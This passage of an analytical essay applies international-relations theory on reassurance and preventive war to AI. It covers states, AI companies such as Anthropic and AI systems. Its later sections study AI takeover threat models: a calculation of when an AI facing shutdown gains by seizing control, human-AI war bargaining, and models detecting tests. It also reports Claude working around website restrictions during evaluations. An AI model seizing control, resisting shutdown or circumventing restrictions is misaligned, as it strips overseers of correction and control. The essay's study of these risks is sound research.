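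The effects ran in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first-round stakes were lowest, fewer than 60 per cent of cooperative moves came from benign players, compared with nearly 85 per cent when the stakes were highest. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were intermediate.

Players still cooperated much less than they should have. In theory, every benign pair should have cooperated in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With all levels of trust taken together, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40 per cent. It reached 54 per cent when players knew there was a two-thirds chance that their partner was benign. When that chance was one-third, between 60 and 80 per cent of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

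Many players earned less than they could have because they were too pessimistic. With high trust and a first round worth 0.6 times the second, a benign player could expect to earn $0.91 by cooperating first and $0.65 by defecting. Benign players who defected when cooperating would have earned them more guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

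Yoder and Haynes accept that policymakers may be more rational than students. But a student who trusts the wrong partner loses less than a dollar, while a government might lose its country. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to how states behave. The finding that initial distrust makes reassurance harder seems more likely to apply to states, and it counts against Kydd's more optimistic claims.

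### Why a rising state is harder to believe

Cooperation in Kydd's first round is informative because a greedy state could gain by cheating straight away. But a state that expects to be much stronger later would rather wait. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that this makes a rising state's good behaviour a poor guide to its future conduct. While it is weak, stronger states can punish it, so it cooperates whatever its aims. If it is hostile, it also has a strong reason to hide its aims until its rivals can no longer stop its rise.

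China was in this position in the early 2000s. It had shown little sign of revisionism, but American observers knew that a hostile China would also have cooperated, because cooperation helped it avoid containment and keep growing, so the United States hedged. Gorbachev's task was easier in this respect because other states were becoming less vulnerable to the declining Soviet Union and had already seen how it behaved at the height of its power. The position of a country pulling ahead in AI looks more like China's in 2000 than the Soviet Union's in 1987.

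Rivals can also make it harder for a state to show its intentions by rewarding every friendly act and punishing every hostile one. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) shows that this gives hostile states a stronger reason to cooperate, so cooperation is weaker evidence of what a state intends. A government may have to choose between getting a rival to cooperate now and learning what that rival wants.

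### What a costly promise can achieve

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They argue that reassuring rivals would serve American interests, since a frightened rival might start a preventive war.

In the model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It first sends a signal of size m. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it attacks, each side loses c. If it does not, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it to dominate the rival. An aggressive leader gains V_D from domination, while a restrained leader gains nothing. The rival loses V_B, which is larger than c, if the leader dominates it. If the leader holds back, both sides get zero, apart from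 any loss from sending the signal.

The simplest signal is a sunk cost, which the leader pays at once and never recovers. Suppose c is 10 and V_D is 100. A restrained leader would pay up to 10 to avoid a war. An aggressive leader would pay up to 110, because peace saves it the 10 and also lets it go on to gain 100. An aggressive leader will therefore pay any sunk cost that a restrained leader would, so the rival learns nothing from seeing it paid. Installment costs, which the leader keeps paying whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, fail for the same reason.

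A leader ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its promise. If dominating its rival is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and the penalty is 30, the leader would still gain 70 by dominating, so it would make the promise and then break it. If the penalty is 100, it would gain nothing by breaking the promise. The penalty, m, therefore restrains an aggressive leader only if it is at least as large as the value of domination, V_D. Both types of leader would then make the promise, so the rival still couldn't tell them apart, but it wouldn't need to, because neither type would gain by breaking the promise.

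A penalty that large is hard to find. Leaders usually commit themselves by making a public promise, so that voters or other countries will punish them for breaking it. American voters might not mind if their president broke a promise to an adversary and the country gained from it. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. Allies might object more, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need them.

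Reducible costs avoid this problem because they work like a deposit. The leader hands over something valuable and gets it back only if it keeps its promise. The deposit still has to be worth at least V_D, and a sum that seems huge today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But the prospect of recovering artefacts probably wouldn't deter a government set on world domination.

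### When the leader's motives may change

A promise can also fail because the leader's motives change. Patell and Guest let p be the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gets its advantage, through a change of government or a change of heart. The rival's expected loss is p × V_B if it waits and c if it attacks, so it should hold back only if p is at most c/V_B. With c = 10 and V_B = 100, the limit is 10 per cent. An American president can serve only two elected terms, so a rival could easily think the risk was higher than that.

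The calculation assumes that a leader that turned aggressive would use its advantage. But in the earlier model, a penalty of at least V_D deters even an aggressive leader. A change of motives is therefore dangerous only if the penalty was already too small, or if the new leader values domination so highly that the penalty no longer deters it.

The limit on p is also much higher if the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is achievable. If it thinks the leader has only a 25 per cent chance of getting one, the expected loss from waiting falls to a quarter of what it was, and the limit rises from 10 to 40 per cent. If the chance is 10 per cent or less, an attack would not be worthwhile even if the leader were certain to turn aggressive. A rival that expects to catch up after a few years also has less to fear, because domination would be temporary.

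Patell and Guest make the same point without these figures, and it is the most encouraging part of their argument. The leader only has to keep its rivals' fears below the level at which war looks like the better choice, which does not require proving that it will never turn aggressive.

Regular diplomacy can help, even though private assurances cost nothing to give, because repeated meetings let rivals notice if a government's aims are changing. AI was among the planned topics of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

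### Rules for models, chips abroad and locked weapons

Patell and Guest also propose ways to make domination harder. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents where developers describe how an AI system should behave. A modest version would only add to the evidence of American intentions. In the ambitious version, American AI systems would refuse to help subjugate another country even if the US government told them to.

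Developers can't yet make such refusals reliable, and anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train the refusals away. A rival would have to inspect the model, keep checking that nobody had altered it, and rule out a secret model in a hidden data centre. The United States would be reluctant to allow inspections that might reveal how its best systems work. Even a model that followed the rule could invent something for peaceful purposes that the military then turned into a weapon, or help to build a successor without the rule.

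Another proposal is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies and agencies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The chips would serve as a deposit that can stay in place indefinitely. If the deposit were money, a leading state could wait to get it back and then attack. The United States might try to recapture the chips, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival, before the host could react.

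Rivals could count the chips in the host country fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to know how many the United States had kept at home. If the chips at home were enough on their own, the deposit would not deter much. It would also stop being a deterrent once the United States had weapons that worked without the chips abroad.

The most direct approach is to build weapons that can fire only after detecting an attack, so that a country could defend itself with them but not start a war. Eric Drexler described such "active shields" in 1987. The electronic locks that prevent unauthorised people from launching American nuclear weapons are a partial precedent, although they leave the government free to fire.

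A rival would need to know that the locks were real, that the United States was not building unlocked replacements, and that locked weapons made up most of its arsenal. The sensors would also have to resist deception, since the owner might fake an attack to unlock its weapons and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A missile that shuts down when it enters a particular country's airspace is easier to design and check, because it only has to determine its own location.

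Other measures need no new technology. Congress could demand a greater say over first strikes, which would make it harder for a president acting alone to use a decisive advantage. The law would need careful wording to cover strikes by AI systems. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A sudden strike by AI systems might not meet either condition.

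Patell and Guest do not expect any single measure to be enough, and they consider the chip deposit and the locked weapons far beyond what the US government would accept today. Of the three main proposals, the chip deposit seems the most promising, because rivals could verify at least part of it and it would not depend on an AI system or a sensor working perfectly.

### Would a rival attack first?

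How much a leader needs to reassure its rivals depends on how tempted they are to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that the threat of sabotage would deter states from trying to dominate through AI. Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND disagrees in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026). He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either would know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

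Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, so such buildings are vulnerable. But damaging a few sites in the Gulf is a much smaller task than destroying the AI industry of a nuclear power.

Patell and Guest's model assumes that a preventive war always stops the leader. A rival would also have less reason to attack if the war might fail. If it had only an even chance of stopping the leader, the limit on p in the original example would double from 10 to 20 per cent. If the rival also saw only a 25 per cent chance that the leader would gain a decisive advantage, the limit would be 80 per cent.

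Zachary Burdette, a researcher at RAND, has co-written work arguing that AI could cause a major war but probably won't. His paper with Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the variables that would push leaders towards preventive attack. According to the newsletter Import AI, the danger is greatest if leaders are convinced that AI will be extremely powerful. A leader who doubts this has little reason to accept the certain losses of a war to prevent an advantage that may never come.

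Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They are less confident of this if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. They think a state might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

If a leader announces special rules for AI weapons to reassure its rivals, it may convince them that such weapons are on the way. Patell and Guest think this risk is probably worth taking, because the rules would be only weak evidence that a decisive advantage was close. That is plausible if the leader changes congressional oversight, but less plausible if it starts moving its chips abroad.

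## Do AI companies and AI systems fit the distinction?

Private companies build the leading AI systems, and some of them explain their part in the race by arguing that if they hold back, a less careful rival will lead instead. This is how a security seeker reasons, although the argument concerns the whole world's safety and not just the company's.

### A careful company in a race

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is a good test case because it presents itself as the cautious competitor. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) gives another reason for wanting to lead, which is that a successful company that takes precautions can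 get others to copy them, partly because new recruits tell the firms they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He acknowledges that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that its lead also speeds up the whole field.

Much depends on that concession, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10 per cent if a careless company leads and 5 per cent if a careful one does. If the careful company enters the race with an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 10 per cent to 7.5 per cent. But if its entry speeds up the race enough to add three points to both figures, the overall risk is 10.5 per cent, higher than if it had stayed out. If the careless company then copies enough precautions to bring its figure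 back down to 10 per cent, the overall risk is 9 per cent, and entering was worthwhile.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company itself warns about, and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". More than 1,000 people signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). The center also complains that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

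Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, warned of a company that convinces itself that its own dominance is good for everyone. Such a company is closer to a security seeker whose idea of safety keeps expanding, as Britain's did on the approaches to India, than to a wolf. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had made a similar argument in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), writing that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government.

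The dropped commitments are weak evidence of greed, because a frightened company might have dropped them too. The center's own *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other and their foreign competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026). An insider's account is better evidence than a press release, but either fear or ambition could make a company preoccupied with its rivals.

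Anthropic's support for a slowdown is ambiguous as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race when Amodei proposed a slowdown, and one that preserved the ranking would suit a greedy leader well. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of its motives. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access. Outsiders can check the second claim more easily than the first.

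In a reply to Amodei (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues for the much more demanding step of pausing AI research as soon as possible, trying hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resuming only if the talks fail. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A security seeker that expected China to continue its research would also oppose a pause for this reason.

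Anthropic also openly has aims beyond safety. It wants to cure diseases, and it raised more than $81 billion from investors who expect a return. Such aims count as greed in Glaser's sense, however admirable they are, so Anthropic cannot be a pure security seeker. The important question is how much risk it would impose on others to pursue them, which is unclear from its public record.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that it will race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead for safety research and then gamble on a "pivotal act". This is a single decisive step that would make the world safe from dangerous AI. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month, which would leave little time for the research. Anthropic has not announced such a plan. If the pivotal act involved coercing other countries,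 it would be revisionist behaviour.

### Law at home and suspicion abroad

Unlike states, companies have an authority above them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Nobody could expect a great power to obey such an order. A government can also force all the companies in its territory to slow down together, so none of them has to trust the others to do it. Amodei's proposed legislation, which includes speed limits on AI that improves itself, relies on this power.

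A company that wants the whole market is ambitious but not revisionist, as long as it grows by selling things. It would become revisionist if it used its AI to coerce governments. The law can prevent this only while the state is stronger than the company, so in practice it could not restrain a company with a decisive strategic advantage.

Foreign governments may not care about the difference between a company and its government. Patell and Guest give the example of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated this private achievement as an extension of American state power. Such researchers have more reason to take that view now. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI but began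 seeking defence partnerships between 2024 and 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. A Chinese planner who reads a company's promise of restraint therefore has to consider whether Washington would respect it.

### Power as a means

If AI systems come to pursue goals of their own, they might one day fit the distinction better than the companies that build them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable system with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged, improve its abilities and acquire resources, because these would help it reach the goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that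 agents with very different final goals would all find power, resources and survival useful.

Rendall and colleagues note that such arguments resemble neorealism, the school of Waltz and Mearsheimer, which explains states' behaviour more by their situation than by their particular aims. They also describe a kind of natural selection, in which governments will probably want AI that serves their own interests, and those that do not put power first may lose influence to those that do.

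In both theories power is a means to other goals, whereas a "wolf" state seeks conquest for its own sake. The theories differ, though, because a great power seeks power to survive, while for an AI system even survival may be only a means. For example, a system whose only goal is to finish a calculation by Friday has no reason to keep running after that.

How much power such a system would seek depends on its goal. A system that keeps one warehouse stocked needs only a limited number of lorries, but one that computes as many digits of pi as possible can always use another computer. Bostrom warned that even a system with a limited goal might keep seeking resources, because it could always use them to become slightly more certain that it had succeeded.

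### What would make an AI insatiable

Suppose an agent controls 1 per cent of all resources and can take a gamble that has a 5 per cent chance of giving it everything but leaves it with nothing if it loses. If its utility, the value it places on an outcome, is proportional to its resources, the gamble is worth 0.05 and keeping what it has is worth 0.01, so it accepts. If its utility is the square root of its resources, the gamble is worth 0.05 and keeping what it has is worth 0.10, so it refuses.

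Both agents would like to have everything, but the first gambles whenever its chance of winning is above 1 per cent, and the second only when it is above 10 per cent. An agent is insatiable in the dangerous sense if an extra unit of resources is worth the same to it however much it already has. It will then risk all it owns on a small chance of winning far more, as a wolf would, even though it does not value conquest for its own sake.

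An agent with modest aims may also take gambles that are unlikely to succeed if it has little to defend. An AI system that expects its developers to shut it down or retrain it towards different goals stands to lose most of what it values by doing nothing. In Schweller's formula, its y is close to zero, so even a small x makes x − y positive, which makes the system revisionist.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates when such a system would gain by seizing control. In the model, the AI earns a reward of 1 in each period it runs, and values each period's reward at 99 per cent of the previous period's. If humans have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down in each period, cooperation is worth about 50. Seizing control removes that risk and is worth 99, minus whatever the AI loses in the takeover. The AI therefore gains from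 a takeover if it loses less than about 49 periods' reward in the process. If it values each period's reward at only half the previous period's, it has no reason to seize control at the same risk of shutdown, even if the takeover involves no loss.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If an attempt can fail and leave the AI with nothing, but has no other downside, the far-sighted system needs about a 51 per cent chance of success to make it worthwhile. If the risk of shutdown rises to 10 per cent per period, a 9 per cent chance is enough. The threat of shutdown, which humans need for their own safety, can therefore make a system with the wrong goals more willing to attempt a takeover. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a security dilemma in which either side might strike first. A system that values human control highly enough would not face this dilemma, because the takeover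 itself would be a loss to it.

### Bargains between humans and AI systems

Even enemies would usually do better to settle than to fight, so conflicting goals alone do not explain war. The philosopher Simon Goldstein starts from this point in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) and applies Fearon's bargaining model of war to AI systems with roughly human-level power. If each side has an even chance of winning everything at stake, and war would destroy 20 per cent of it, fighting is worth 40 per cent of the total to each. Both sides would therefore prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40 per cent.

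Goldstein thinks that humans and AI systems would often fail to agree on such a division, for three reasons:

- **They may disagree about who would win.** If humans think they have a 90 per cent chance and the AIs think they have a 70 per cent chance, humans will demand at least 72 per cent of the total and the AIs at least 56 per cent, which is impossible. Test scores say little about who would win a war, and no earlier war between humans and AIs exists to learn from.
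- **The balance of power may shift.** AI systems are likely to grow stronger, perhaps in sudden jumps, so humans could not trust them to keep to today's terms. An agreement to install an off-switch would itself shift power, because an AI that accepted it would be weaker in every later negotiation.
- **They may lack obvious places to stop.** Human enemies have often limited their wars at a coastline or by sparing civilians. AI systems may have no territory, cities or civilians, so neither side would know which limits the other expected it to respect.

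A rising power that is content with its position has less reason to fight, and trade can help make it content. Peter Salib and Goldstein build on this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). In their basic game, humans and an AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Under present law, humans own the AI and can switch it off, so each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Both sides could then profit from trade, which a war would end. In Schweller's terms, the rights would raise y by giving the AI something to defend.

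This could work well with an AI that has limited needs. Suppose trade raises its share of all resources to 10 per cent and it has no use for more. It would not fight even with a 90 per cent chance of victory, because it would risk everything for no gain. An insatiable AI with the same share would no longer accept the 5 per cent gamble, so the rights would restrain it for a while. But it would fight once its chance of winning everything rose above 10 per cent, and it could spend its earnings on improving that chance.

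Goldstein's bargains have the same limit. An insatiable AI with a 90 per cent chance of winning a war that destroyed 20 per cent of all resources would demand at least 72 per cent of the total to keep the peace, and more if its odds improved. Goldstein also proposes capping AI capabilities. A cap could hold back even an insatiable agent by keeping its chance of victory low, but it would not make the agent content.

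### Are AI systems enough like states?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that instrumental convergence is as strong as its supporters think. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he argues that rational agents with randomly selected desires would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more options open later. He finds no similar tendency towards self-preservation, self-improvement or gaining resources, and concludes that the thesis gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

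Saklakov takes the opposite view, relying on a proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a broad class of models, the best policy for most goals is to avoid shutdown. Gallow's result and this proof both concern goals drawn at random, whereas developers train systems to complete long and profitable tasks, for which money, computers and staying switched on are useful. This difference is a good reply to Gallow, but it also weakens Saklakov's case, because developers can also train systems to accept shutdown.

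States also last for generations, while an AI model may run as thousands of copies with different instructions until a new version replaces it. It is hard to say which of these would be the actor with a motive. Goldstein replies that AIs would not need a government to fight a war. He argues that they might start with strikes at the companies that employ them, then pool resources and protect one another, and that even poorly coordinated systems could wage something like a guerrilla war. This shows that copies could act together, but not that they would want the same things. A copy managing one firm's accounts has no obvious stake in the survival of a copy working for a competing firm. The comparison with a state is more convincing for many copies working on one long task, or for copies that share a lasting goal from training.

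Developers can also shape a system's motives and partly inspect them, which no government can do with a foreign rival. They can test the same model in thousands of invented crises, whereas historians cannot rerun July 1914 with a more confident Germany. But Rendall and colleagues point out that training rewards behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Models can also often detect that they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. Good behaviour by a weak system may therefore reveal as little about its goals as China's good behaviour did while it was rising.

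Misconduct by AI systems provides some evidence about their motives. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Rendall and colleagues cite other incidents from 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get a reward. This behavior looks much more like persistence at a task than a desire for power. A power-seeking system would probably collect access its task did not require, keep it after the task was over, and resist attempts to take it away.

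Persistence is only partly reassuring, because instrumental convergence starts when a system treats a restriction as an obstacle to its task, whether or not the system wants power. The websites in Anthropic's report were obstacles to small tasks, but a more capable system with a larger task might treat people as obstacles.
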